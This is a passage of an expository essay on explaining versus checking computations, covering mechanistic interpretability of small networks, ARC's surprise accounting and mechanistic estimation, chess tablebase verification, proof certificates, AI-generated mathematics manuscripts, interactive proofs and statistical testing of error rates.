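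If the applicant only wants to know whether the program had grounds for rejecting them, either reason is enough. But someone who hears only about the essay and interview might improve the essay, apply again and get the same result, because the other reason still holds. This applicant needs to know that the interview appears in both reasons, so passing it could be enough to change the decision. Someone checking whether the program ever penalises a particular group needs a different kind of answer, because no explanation of one applicant's rejection can show that it never does. *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (2023) also notes that a single answer from a decision tree can have exponentially many reasons.

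A player in the middle of a game needs only a winning move now and another after the opponent replies, and a table provides both. The whole proof tree matters to someone who wants to understand why the move wins, but only if it is small enough to follow or a concept explains what its branches have in common.

Even an answer from the random table can have a useful partial explanation. Flipping any one bit has an even chance of changing the answer, so a person who wants the other answer has about ten one-bit changes to choose from. Knowing that changing the fourth bit would work may be all they need, but it gives no information about which bit to change in the next input.

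## When a neural network learns the function, can the network be explained instead?

If people can't find a rule in a table of answers, they can train a neural network on the table and look for the rule in the network. This might work because a small network can match only a tiny fraction of possible tables. A table of random one-bit answers to every 20-bit input contains 1,048,576 bits. A network with 10,000 weights of 32 bits each is specified by only 320,000 bits, so it can reproduce at most one in 2⁷²⁸⁵⁷⁶ of the possible tables. If a network that small matches the whole table, the answers almost certainly follow some regularity, and the weights must contain it in some form.

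A network that reproduces every answer in a table but is smaller than the table can't be storing each answer separately, so it must hold the function in a shorter form. That form may be no easier to use than a cipher's instructions, which are also far shorter than the list of answers they produce. This argument doesn't apply to a network larger than the table, because it has room to store every answer separately.

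### Memorising or finding a rule

In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues took 50,000 small photographs from ten classes and relabeled each with a class chosen at random, so the labels followed no pattern. Standard image-recognition networks learned all 50,000 labels, then did no better than chance on new photographs. The labels amount to about 166,000 bits, and one of the networks had more than 1.6 million weights to store them in. Such a network puts a particular training photograph in the class "frog" only because the training data gave it that label.

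Networks of the same design, trained on the true labels, classify most new photographs correctly. They could also have memorised those labels, so something in training must lead them to rules that carry over to new cases.

One explanation is that a large share of a network's possible weight settings compute simple functions. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2019), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, studied small networks that take seven bits and return one. There are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. They chose a network's weights at random ten billion times and recorded which function it computed each time. If all the functions had been equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. Instead, some simple functions appeared repeatedly, and complex ones were far rarer.

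This is evidence about random weights, and it supports a claim about training only if trained networks have the same bias. The bias also depends on the network's design, and Yang and Salman (2019) found that it largely disappears for some designs. A function that is simple for a person to describe can also be hard for a network to learn. Parity takes one sentence to define, but Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah showed in 2017 that the usual training methods fail to learn which of many bits count towards a parity.

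### Addition on a circle

Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a network that first memorised answers and later learned a rule. The task was to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the sum was 113 or more, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, and the researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, on about 30% of them. The network had over 200,000 weights, so its size did not show whether it had learned a rule or memorised the answers.

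The network soon got the training examples right but did badly on the rest. After much more training, with a penalty on large weights, it also answered almost all the others correctly. From its weights and internal signals, Nanda and colleagues worked out how:

1. The network represents each number x by the cosine and sine of the angle 2πkx/113, which is a point on a circle. The number k sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 go round the circle.
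2. It combines the points for the two inputs with the identities cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v and sin(u + v) = sin u cos v + cos u sin v. This gives the point for their sum.
3. It gives each possible answer c a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer.

Subtracting 113 needs no separate step, because 150 and 37 are the same point on the circle. An answer that is off by one scores 0.998 with k = 1, nearly as high as the right answer, but −0.94 with k = 50. The network adds up the scores for several values of k, which makes the right answer stand out. The network failed when Nanda and colleagues removed the signals for these values of k, and it improved slightly when they removed the other signals.

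A person can follow these steps to predict the network's answer to a new sum. But the steps explain the network rather than the function, because people already knew how to add.

They also don't apply to every network that does this task. IAIFI, a US institute for research on AI and physics, describes later work in which small changes to a network's design led abruptly to a different method, called Pizza. This method averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre of the circle, so the line's direction identifies the answer. If the two points are nearly opposite each other, their midpoint is close to the centre and the direction is hard to determine, so the network needs several circles.

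Even in these networks, nobody had fully explained how one layer of neurons handled the cosines and sines. Yip and colleagues found in 2024 that the neurons in a Pizza network together approximate an integral, with each neuron contributing something like one thin rectangle to the area under a curve. Liao (2024) reports in *Automated Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that large language models, like these small networks, use circular representations for this type of addition.

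### Turning an explanation into a proof

The best-known explanation of a small network had a gap that a separate study had to fill, which raises the problem of how to tell when an explanation is complete. Gross, Agrawal, Chan and colleagues proposed a test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained small transformers to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Anyone can prove a network's exact accuracy, without understanding how it works, by running it on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. Someone who does understand it can skip most of those runs and still prove a lower bound on its accuracy.

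Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and a more faithful understanding gave a better guarantee. The main obstacle was the many small errors that remain when an explanation treats an approximate pattern in the weights as exact. These errors probably mostly cancel out, but a proof has to allow for the possibility that they all add up in the same direction.

The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, supported this research and wanted a standard that doesn't require proof. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the center's work as an attempt to verify how a network will behave by using mathematical explanations instead of ones in ordinary language.

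The explanation is a mechanistic estimate, an estimate of the network's behaviour deduced from its structure. Running a network on 1,000 random inputs and counting the correct answers also gives an estimate of its accuracy, but that estimate isn't mechanistic, because it depends on the other inputs being like the sampled ones. A mechanistic estimate can still be poor, such as estimating that a network that chooses among ten positions is 10% accurate without looking at its weights.

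Surprise accounting measures how good such an explanation is. An event with a chance of 1 in 2ᵏ counts as k bits of surprise. Suppose a logic circuit takes eight bits and returns 1 for all 256 inputs. Someone who expected each answer to be a coin toss would have 256 bits of surprise. They then notice that the circuit's last step returns 1 if either of two signals is 1, and that one signal is the third input bit and the other is that bit reversed. One of the signals is always 1, so the circuit always returns 1. Two coincidences remain. Both signals come from the same input bit, which had a 1 in 8 chance and counts as 3 bits, and exactly one is reversed, which had a 1 in 2 chance and counts as 1 bit. The explanation therefore reduces the total surprise from 256 bits to 4.

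The total surprise includes the coincidences inside the explanation and whatever remains surprising afterwards. Some coincidences are to be expected, because training selected the network for accuracy rather than picking it at random. The Center considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no more than the number of bits of selection used to choose it.

### Forty bits for ten parameters

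The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, applies this standard to a collection of very small networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters each. The family that the Center's researchers have studied longest finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 3, 7, 5, the answer is the third position.

These networks read one number at a time and store the outputs of d neurons as memory. For each new number, a network multiplies the old memory by one set of weights, adds the new number times another set, and replaces any negative results with 0. At the end, a third set of weights turns the memory into a score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the answer. For a list of n numbers, the network has d + d² + nd parameters.

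The smallest network described has d = 2 and n = 2, and ten parameters. With two numbers, the second largest is the smaller one. The network gets this wrong on about one in 13,000 random lists.

To explain why the network is so accurate, the researchers looked at the difference between its two scores. Because the network only adds, multiplies by fixed weights and replaces negative values with 0, this difference has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the two numbers. The coefficients a₀ and a₁ are always positive, but they change depending on where the point (x₀, x₁) lies in the plane, which is divided into six regions by straight lines from the origin. In four regions, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to prove that every answer is right. The other two regions contain the line x₀ = x₁, where a small difference between the coefficients causes errors.

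| What the researchers checked | Bits of surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten parameters | 10 |
| Whether each of the four memory-to-memory weights is larger or smaller than 1, ignoring its sign | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four regions | 4 |
| That the coefficients agree to within about 1 part in 2¹¹ in each of the other two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The last check also gives the error rate. If the coefficients differ by 1 part in 2,048 (2¹¹), the line where the network switches its answer is tilted by about 1/4,096 of a radian from where it should be. The wrong answers fall in two regions that together cover 1/2,048 of a radian out of a full circle of 2π, or about 1 in 13,000. Estimating the accuracy this precisely by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

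Almost no surprise remains after the calculation, so the total is about 40 bits. The researchers think this plausibly matches the amount of selection training did, because training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. They didn't measure that amount, so whether they met their own standard is partly a matter of judgement.

They could also use their analysis to build a version that is always right. Its two memory values end up as x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁, with negative values replaced by 0. If the numbers are 3 and 5, the memory values are 2 and 0, and the first position gets the higher score. If the numbers are 5 and 3, the memory values are 0 and 2, and the second position gets the higher score. The method is to subtract one number from the other and look at the sign. Most people would accept this as an explanation, and it is much shorter than the list of 40 bits. But the trained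 network only approximates this subtraction, and the 40 bits are needed to show how closely.

### Where the analysis stopped

The next network has 32 parameters, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. The researchers thought checking its regions one by one would take too many steps to count as an explanation, so they used approximate symmetries in the weights to treat similar regions together. Their accuracy estimates were about as good as sampling with the same amount of computing. They think they "more-or-less" understand the network, although they are less sure than with the ten-parameter one. They also built an improved version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

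The third network has 16 memory neurons and 432 parameters. It reads a list of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so checking every region would involve more bits of surprise than the weights contain. The researchers instead looked for neurons with a recognisable purpose.

They found that neurons 2 and 4 work almost independently of the others. Neuron 2 holds approximately the largest number so far, not counting the latest one, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. For the list 3, 7, 5, they change as follows:

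| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 |

Neurons 6 and 7 use these values. Neuron 7 holds the largest number so far minus the latest one, which is 7 − 5 = 2 at the end of this list. Neuron 6 does the same but ignores the next-to-last number. Without the 7, the largest number is 5, so neuron 6 holds 5 − 5 = 0. So the latest number isn't the largest, but would be if the one before it were missing, which means 5 is the second-largest number. Neuron 1 does a similar calculation, leaving out the third-to-last number.

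The researchers extended this idea to all ten positions and built a network with 22 neurons that is right 99% of the time. However, they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to their own. The five neurons they had explained have few strong connections, while most of the other 11 have many. They also had no way to handle the errors from treating approximate weights as exact, which matter more for the more complicated neurons. They have a good idea of what part of the network does, but no mechanistic estimate of its accuracy that can compete with sampling. They say producing one would be a major breakthrough.

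Readers on LessWrong responded to the challenge and explained more of the network. One found that the signals reaching four of the neurons closely fit a formula based on the two largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared. Martin Keane found that removing almost any neuron greatly reduces the network's accuracy, so it must use more than the five neurons that the researchers had explained. He also found that the network is always right when every number except the two largest is set to zero, which suggests that its errors come from interference by the smaller numbers.

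In Keane's account, the memory follows a spiral as the network reads the list, and the angle it has reached shows the position of the second-largest number. A correction about a quarter the size of the main signal depends on whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. Keane noticed that once a large number has arrived, the set of neurons at zero follows a stable pattern. For a given pattern, the remaining steps only multiply and add, so one can combine them into a single calculation.

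This sounds much more like a method than a list of neurons does. Keane called his description lengthy, with "a fair amount of hand waving". When someone asked him to use it to estimate the network's accuracy from its weights, he replied that he was getting close, but in his later comments he describes the network's behaviour without giving such an estimate.

### Estimates that beat sampling

The Center has increasingly set aside full understanding for a target that is easier to measure. In the 2025 post *ARC progress update*, Eric calls it the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that for every type of network, some mechanistic method estimates average behaviour at least as accurately as random sampling in the same time. The method may use an explanation of the network about as long as the list of its weights. Since such an explanation could simply state the average, the full version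 requires the explanation to work for a question chosen at random from many about the network.

The ban on generalising from examples can leave a mechanistic estimator with an odd answer. Suppose a network takes 20 bits, and someone who knows nothing about its structure expects it to answer 1 half the time. They run it on 100 inputs and get 1 every time. A sampler would estimate an average of 100%. A mechanistic estimator would change its answer only for those 100 of the 1,048,576 possible inputs, which raises its average from 50% to about 50.005%. If the network does always answer 1, Eric expects that a short explanation exists, and the estimator can't give the right average without it.

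The Alignment Research Center is deliberately this strict because it wants to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic, including in cases too rare to show up in any test. However, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that the Center's researchers have no clear definition of "mechanistic". It also says they don't yet fully understand how to identify a network's structure and use it in an estimate in any non-trivial case.

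Researchers have had more success with networks that have no learned structure. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of networks with random weights over random inputs, without running the networks. The method starts with the distribution of the inputs and approximates how each layer changes it. For example, if a neuron's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the neuron replaces negative values with 0, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. A weighted sum of such averages gives the average input to a neuron in the next layer.

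The signals in a real network don't follow bell curves exactly, and they aren't independent of each other. Wu and colleagues therefore also track how signals vary together, along with quantities called cumulants that measure departures from a bell curve. Including more cumulants improves the estimate but makes the calculation longer.

For a network with n neurons in each layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a typical error of ε. The new method takes time proportional to n/ε², which is less by a factor of n. The proof covers networks with a fixed number of layers and neurons that compute polynomials, and it holds when ε is small enough. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 ordinary neurons, the method was sometimes more than 100 times as efficient as sampling, measured in arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for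 wide random MLPs* notes that the method often took longer to run than sampling, because nobody had seriously tried to optimize it for real hardware.

The new method did especially well with rare events. Sampling N inputs gives almost no information about an event whose probability is far below 1/N. With a similar amount of computing, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%.

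The tested networks have 5 × 256² = 327,680 weights, about 760 times as many as the 432-parameter network that the researchers couldn't explain, so the smaller network's difficulty doesn't come from its number of parameters. With random weights, many small effects combine in a predictable way. Training can make particular complicated interactions matter much more, and the method can't identify which ones. The researchers suspect that an explanation updated at each step of training could identify them, but they haven't shown how.

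### Would a person call this an explanation?

The function in these experiments is easy to understand, since anyone can find the second-largest of ten numbers and say why it is the answer. The difficulty comes entirely from the solution that training found, as with Wolfram's grids, so studying the network can be unnecessary for someone who only wants to understand the function.

The Center's standard also doesn't require a reason for any particular answer. A good estimate of a random network's average output doesn't explain any one output, and there may be no explanation beyond the arithmetic. An estimate of accuracy comes closer, because it has to show why the network's answers usually agree with the right ones, but a person still may not be able to follow it. Eric expects that the explanations may be as incomprehensible as the networks themselves, and that an algorithm will read them. *AlgZoo*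 likewise describes the Center's approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not as "interpretability". By the definition used here, an explanation that only a machine can use is closer to a description of the system.

One could defend the standard because it can expose gaps in a convincing explanation. People can easily find a story about a neuron convincing, as three chess masters did with three different accounts of the same win, but an estimate that disagrees with the measured accuracy shows that something is missing. The two aims can also be achieved together, as in the ten-parameter network, where the analysis that produced the 40 bits led to the subtraction rule. But this isn't guaranteed for larger networks, and a person might understand a network's main idea long before anyone can account for its errors.

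The standard is also hard to apply to a chess network, because deducing how often the network picks a winning move requires reasoning about which moves win. The equivalent reasoning takes one line of mathematics when the task is to find the second-largest number, but nobody knows how to work out which moves win in a 200-move ending without something like the table. Explaining the network's accuracy would therefore seem to require the missing explanation of the function itself.

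The network may also have a gap between a short definition and a long computation. *A Mike's-Eye View* points out that the rules of the games, the training program and a random seed completely determine AlphaZero, the program whose concepts researchers tried to teach to grandmasters. That description is short, but getting the weights from it requires repeating the training. The paper suggests that a useful explanation might be a series of programs that produce the same network, each longer and faster than the one before. This resembles Bennett's trade-off between a program's length and its running time, but it is still only a proposal.

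### Labels for neurons in language models

Researchers who study large language models usually have a more modest goal: finding out what individual parts respond to. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how their hopes rose and then fell. In 2023, researchers found that combinations of neurons matched recognisable concepts better than single neurons did. By 2024 and 2025, different teams were getting different maps of the same model, and a combination labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no obvious connection to religion.

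In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire argued that single neurons are much easier to understand than most researchers had thought. The Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes his example, a neuron in an image model that responds to foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. People had taken this as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata thinks the neuron detects pointed shapes, since it also responds to cats' faces and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

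In 2023, he could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using newer AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. For a more recent model, Qwen3-32B, he puts the figure at roughly 90%, counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this work important but warns that the 2023 and 2026 figures are not directly comparable. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an otherwise hopeful commentary on the essay, regards the field as very far from solving the problem.

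A neuron's main meaning is what usually makes it respond. Estimating the network's accuracy would also require the neuron's exact value and its effect on the final answer, which the main meaning doesn't give. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, told the newspaper that it may be possible to understand some of what a neuron does but hard to guarantee a complete picture. A neuron that responds to pointed objects might have a quite different role when another neuron is also active. The formulas for five neurons in the 432-parameter network are more precise than main meanings, but even they weren't enough to deduce the network's accuracy.

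## How can an answer be checked when it cannot be explained?

A person can know that an answer is right without knowing why. For example, anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051 without knowing how somebody found the two factors. An answer can also be wrong even when the reason given for it is convincing. Checking matters most when there is no explanation, because people then have no reasoning to examine for mistakes and need another way to catch them.

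### Checking a table one move at a time

Nothing in a finished tablebase gives a reason for an entry, but each entry has to fit the entries one move later. For a table that records how many half-moves White needs to force mate, the rules are:

- A position has the mark 0 exactly when Black is checkmated.
- With White to move, the mark is one more than the lowest mark White can reach. If White can't reach a marked position, there is no mark.
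- With Black to move, there is a mark only if Black has a legal move and every move leads to a marked position. The mark is then one more than the highest of these.

If a table passes the check at every position, the whole table is right. The marks of 0 are right by the rules of chess, and if all the marks below n are right, the other two rules make the marks of n right too. White can't force mate from an unmarked position, for the same reason as in backward induction.

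The proof depends on the distances. Suppose a table listed each position only as "won" or "lost". White might have a move from position A to position B, while Black's only move from B leads back to A. The table could list A as won because B is lost, and B as lost because A is won. Both entries would pass the check, although the players could repeat these two moves forever. Distances prevent this because each one is justified by a smaller one.

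Hurd's *Formal Verification of Chess Endgame Databases* describes how people checked endgame tables in practice. Nalimov, who built a widely used set, ran a separate consistency check on each table after generating it. His tables also agreed exactly with another programmer's on the number of mutual zugzwangs (positions in which neither side wants to be the one to move) for all endings with up to five pieces.

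Checking the whole table means looking at every move from every position, which is roughly as much work as building it. Testing a random selection of entries is a poor substitute. If a disk fault changes one entry early on and the program keeps working back from it, thousands of later entries may be wrong and still fit their neighbours. Only the damaged entry fails the test, and a random selection would probably miss it.

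A person can check a single win in an endgame tablebase without trusting the table. In *Verifiability of endgame tablebases*, a computer-chess forum discussion, one participant does this by building the proof tree for the position. White's moves come from the table, and the tree must reach checkmate against every reply. *Formal Verification of Minimax Algorithms* (Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering, 2025) applies a similar standard to game programs that search to a limited depth and reuse stored results. It counts a value as correct if some explicit game tree justifies it. The paper proves that one practical version of such a search always meets this standard and gives a counterexample for another.

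Consistency checks can't catch a mistake that the checking program shares with the table. The table that counted a stalemate as a win for White, an error found through Shapiro's rules, would pass any check that made the same error. To avoid this problem, Hurd wrote the laws of chess in formal logic and had a theorem prover, a program that accepts only valid logical steps, derive the tables from them. He did this for all four-piece endings without pawns, with help from a second program that stores large sets of positions compactly. He proposes in his slides that other tables be tested against the proven ones. *Formally verified tablebase generator in Coq* describes a later project of the same kind.

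A person still has to read the formal laws and agree that they describe chess. Hurd notes that without the condition that keeps the pieces on the board, his definition would describe a game on an infinite board.

None of this explains why a move is good. *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains* (2018) contrasts two ways to prove that a strategy for an ending always wins. One is to enumerate the positions, as above. The other is to combine general statements about the strategy, such as what each kind of move preserves and why the game must end. Only the general statements give a player something to use elsewhere.

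### From two factors to 200 terabytes

A certificate is extra information that makes an answer much easier to check than to find. The factors 83 and 97 are a certificate that 8,051 is not prime. To confirm that 97 is the largest prime factor of 8,051, one can check that both factors are prime. Neither is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, which is enough because both are smaller than 11² = 121.

An example is often a short certificate that something exists, but a certificate that nothing of some kind exists may need to be much longer. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proves a claim of each kind. It shows that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be divided into two groups so that neither group contains three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, and that no such division exists for the numbers from 1 to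 7,825.

A list that assigns each number up to 7,824 to one of the two groups proves the first result, and a computer can check the list in a second. For 7,825, the proof has to rule out all 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways of dividing the numbers, a figure with more than 2,300 digits. Heule and colleagues wrote two constraints for each triple, one to prevent its members from all being in the first group and one to prevent them from all being in the second. They then split the problem into a million cases, which a program solved in about two minutes each on average.

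The program also wrote a proof. Each step adds or removes a constraint, and a separate checking program confirms that no added constraint makes a solvable problem unsolvable. The last step adds a constraint that nothing can satisfy, so the original problem had no solution.

This proof took up almost 200 terabytes, or 14 when compressed. Heule and colleagues instead published a 68-gigabyte file describing the cases, from which anyone can regenerate the proof in about 13,000 hours of processor time and check it in another 16,000. The original computation took about 35,000 hours, so checking saves little work, and the file barely counts as a certificate. Its main advantage is that a reader has to trust the checker and the 19 lines of code that wrote out the constraints, rather than the much more complicated program that solved the problem.

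Heule and colleagues call such proofs, from a human point of view, "a giant heap of random information". They did find something that looks like a reason. Once the number 2,520 has a group, every valid division up to 7,824 puts 5,180 and 5,865 together in one group, and 625 and 7,800 together in the other. But

5,180² + 5,865² = 625² + 7,800² = 7,825²,

so 7,825 can't join either group. A person can check that in a minute. It doesn't explain why those four numbers have to go where they do, and for that there is still only the computation. Heule and colleagues ask whether the theorem has a proof that people can read, or whether an enormous list of cases is the best there is.

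### Mathematical manuscripts with and without formal proofs

Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presents solutions to ten open problems, along with Lean proofs of all ten. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files did not contain "sorry", the word that marks a missing proof. A reader could therefore accept the ten formal statements without working through the 249-page manuscript.

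OpenAI announced a much larger release on 6 October in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. It contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from an evaluation in which an unreleased model tried about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof.

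For the others, a reader has only the written argument. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) said in February, about an earlier set of research problems, that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. This proved true of the October release, whose first withdrawals came within 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reported that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and affected two related ones, and that OpenAI revised 14 more. Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

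Nobody had checked all the other results, so three withdrawals out of 722 don't establish an error rate of 0.4%. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but also expects errors, possibly serious, among the proofs without a Lean version. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 manuscripts in his field and found only one with a formal proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell told reporters that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

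When there is no formal proof, experts can't always check an answer by reading it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin.

A Lean proof is strong evidence for the exact statement written in Lean, which may not be the one people care about. In October, OpenAI claimed to have proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. Proving that the theory exists and has a property called a mass gap is one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. After the Lean code came out, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a fiercely critical blog post, argued that the code proves only that some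 limiting theory exists, without establishing that theory's essential properties. The official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes such a result unless further work establishes those properties. If the post is right, the code could be free of errors and still not solve the existence part of the problem. A later post on the same blog, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, complains that the physicists assessing the result mainly checked that the code matched the written claims.

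The written argument can also differ from the formal one. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares the Lean code for OpenAI's September result on the equations of fluid flow with the accompanying paper. In at least one step, the estimate in the paper is stronger than the one proved in the code, so the code doesn't guarantee that the paper's argument is right. Anders Hansen of Cambridge, who led the comparison, thinks the code probably does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. A reader who studies the paper to learn why the theorem holds may therefore be studying a proof that no computer has checked.

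*Unit* (2026) proposes making formal proofs easier to compare step by step with a detailed written version, but does not claim that agreement on these steps would establish that the two arguments match.

### A checker who asks random questions

A checker can do far less work if they can question whoever claims to have the answer. In this arrangement, called an interactive proof, the person or machine making the claim is the prover, who has a lot of computing power, while the checker has little. The sumcheck protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised around 1990, lets the checker test a claim about a sum too long for them to add up.

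The sum is over a polynomial g with n variables, each of which takes the values 0 and 1, so there are 2ⁿ terms. All arithmetic is modulo a prime number, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by it. The protocol removes one variable at a time:

1. The prover leaves the first variable open, adds up g over all values of the others, and sends the resulting polynomial in that one variable.
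2. The checker adds its values at 0 and 1 and compares the total with the claimed sum.
3. The checker picks a random number, puts it in place of the variable, and takes the result as the new claimed sum.
4. They repeat this for the remaining variables. At the end, the checker works out g once, at the randomly chosen numbers, and compares it with the last claim.

The function g(x, y) = xy + x modulo 101 has the values 0, 0, 1 and 2 at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the true sum is 3. The table shows an honest prover and one who claims that the sum is 4. Both receive the same random challenges, 5 and then 7.

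| Step | Claimed sum 3 | Claimed sum 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First message | 3X | 4X |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| Value at the challenge 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Second message | 5Y + 5 | 10Y + 5 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 5 + 10 = 15 | 5 + 15 = 20 |
| Value at the challenge 7 | 40 | 75 |
| Checker works out g(5, 7) | 40 | 40 |
| Result | Accept | Reject |

The false claim goes undetected until the last step because the dishonest prover always sends a line whose values at 0 and 1 add up correctly. But that line can't be the true one, and two different lines agree at no more than one of the 101 possible challenges. The prover avoids detection only if the checker picks the challenge where the lines agree in one of the two rounds, and the chance of that is less than 2%. Three separate runs with new challenges reduce the chance to about eight in a million.

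The challenges have to be unpredictable. A prover who knew the challenge would be 5 could send 59X + 23 instead of 4X. Its values at 0 and 1 are 23 and 82, which add up to 105, or 4 modulo 101. At 5 its value is 318, or 15 modulo 101, which matches the true line, so the prover can be honest from then on. A record of the exchange is therefore weaker evidence for someone who didn't choose the challenges.

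With 100 variables, the sum has about 10³⁰ terms, but the checker reads only 100 short messages and evaluates g once. Writing "not x" as 1 − x and "x and y" as xy puts logical problems in this form. The sum is then the number of solutions, so a prover can show that there are none without listing the cases.

Adi Shamir soon extended the method to every problem in PSPACE, which is the limit for a single prover. PSPACE includes n × n chess with a limit on the length of games. Without that limit, the problem is EXP-complete, so a single prover can't handle it unless EXP and PSPACE are equal. László Babai, Fortnow and Lund showed that two provers who can't communicate with each other can handle that version too.

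Only the checker saves work. The prover must compute every intermediate sum, including sums at values such as x = 5, which correspond to no actual case. In general this takes exponential time. For the Pythagorean triples, the prover would have to sum over all 2⁷⁸²⁵ divisions, and the case-splitting that made the original proof possible doesn't directly supply those sums. For computations that are already feasible and divide well into parallel parts, Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum designed a protocol in 2008 that a prover with realistic computing power can carry out. Under any protocol, the prover must still be able to compute the answer.

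The fact that 40 equals 40 makes the checker in the example highly confident that the sum is 3, but nothing in the exchange explains why the sum is 3.

### What 3,000 tests without an error show

When a system provides no certificate and can't act as a prover, people can still test it on inputs whose answers they know. If its error rate is p, the chance that it passes all N independent random tests is (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/N. So if it makes no errors in N tests, its error rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence.

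For N = 3,000, the bound is one error in 1,000. If that were the true rate, the chance of seeing no errors would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%. A higher rate would make that chance smaller.

Checking a system's answers against known ones requires no access to its workings, but every test needs a right answer. A tablebase gives this for a small chess ending, while an expert may need weeks to determine whether a new mathematical proof is correct.

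Testing also reveals very little about rare errors. A system that fails once in a million inputs has only a 0.3% chance of failing during 3,000 tests, but it will fail about ten times in ten million questions. Lowering the bound on the error rate to one in a million takes about three million tests without an error. The ten-parameter network that compares two numbers makes one error in 13,000 lists, so it would pass 3,000 tests without an error about 79% of the time. Mechanistic estimates are meant for failures this rare and rarer, but researchers can't yet make good ones for most trained networks.

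The bound holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. Suppose 1% of the test inputs, or about 30 of the 3,000, are of some unusual kind. Thirty tests without an error show only that the error rate for that kind is below about 10%. If the system later receives only inputs of this kind, its error rate could be 100 times the original bound. If the unusual kind instead makes up one input in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that the tests contain none.

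The ten-parameter network has this weakness. All its errors occur when the two numbers are nearly equal, and it is wrong around half the time for pairs that differ by less than about one part in 2,000. Despite its excellent average accuracy, it would be useless to someone who needed it only for near-ties. An opponent can deliberately cause such a shift toward harder cases, as Jansen's rook-playing program did to its human subjects.

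### A system's own account of its reasons

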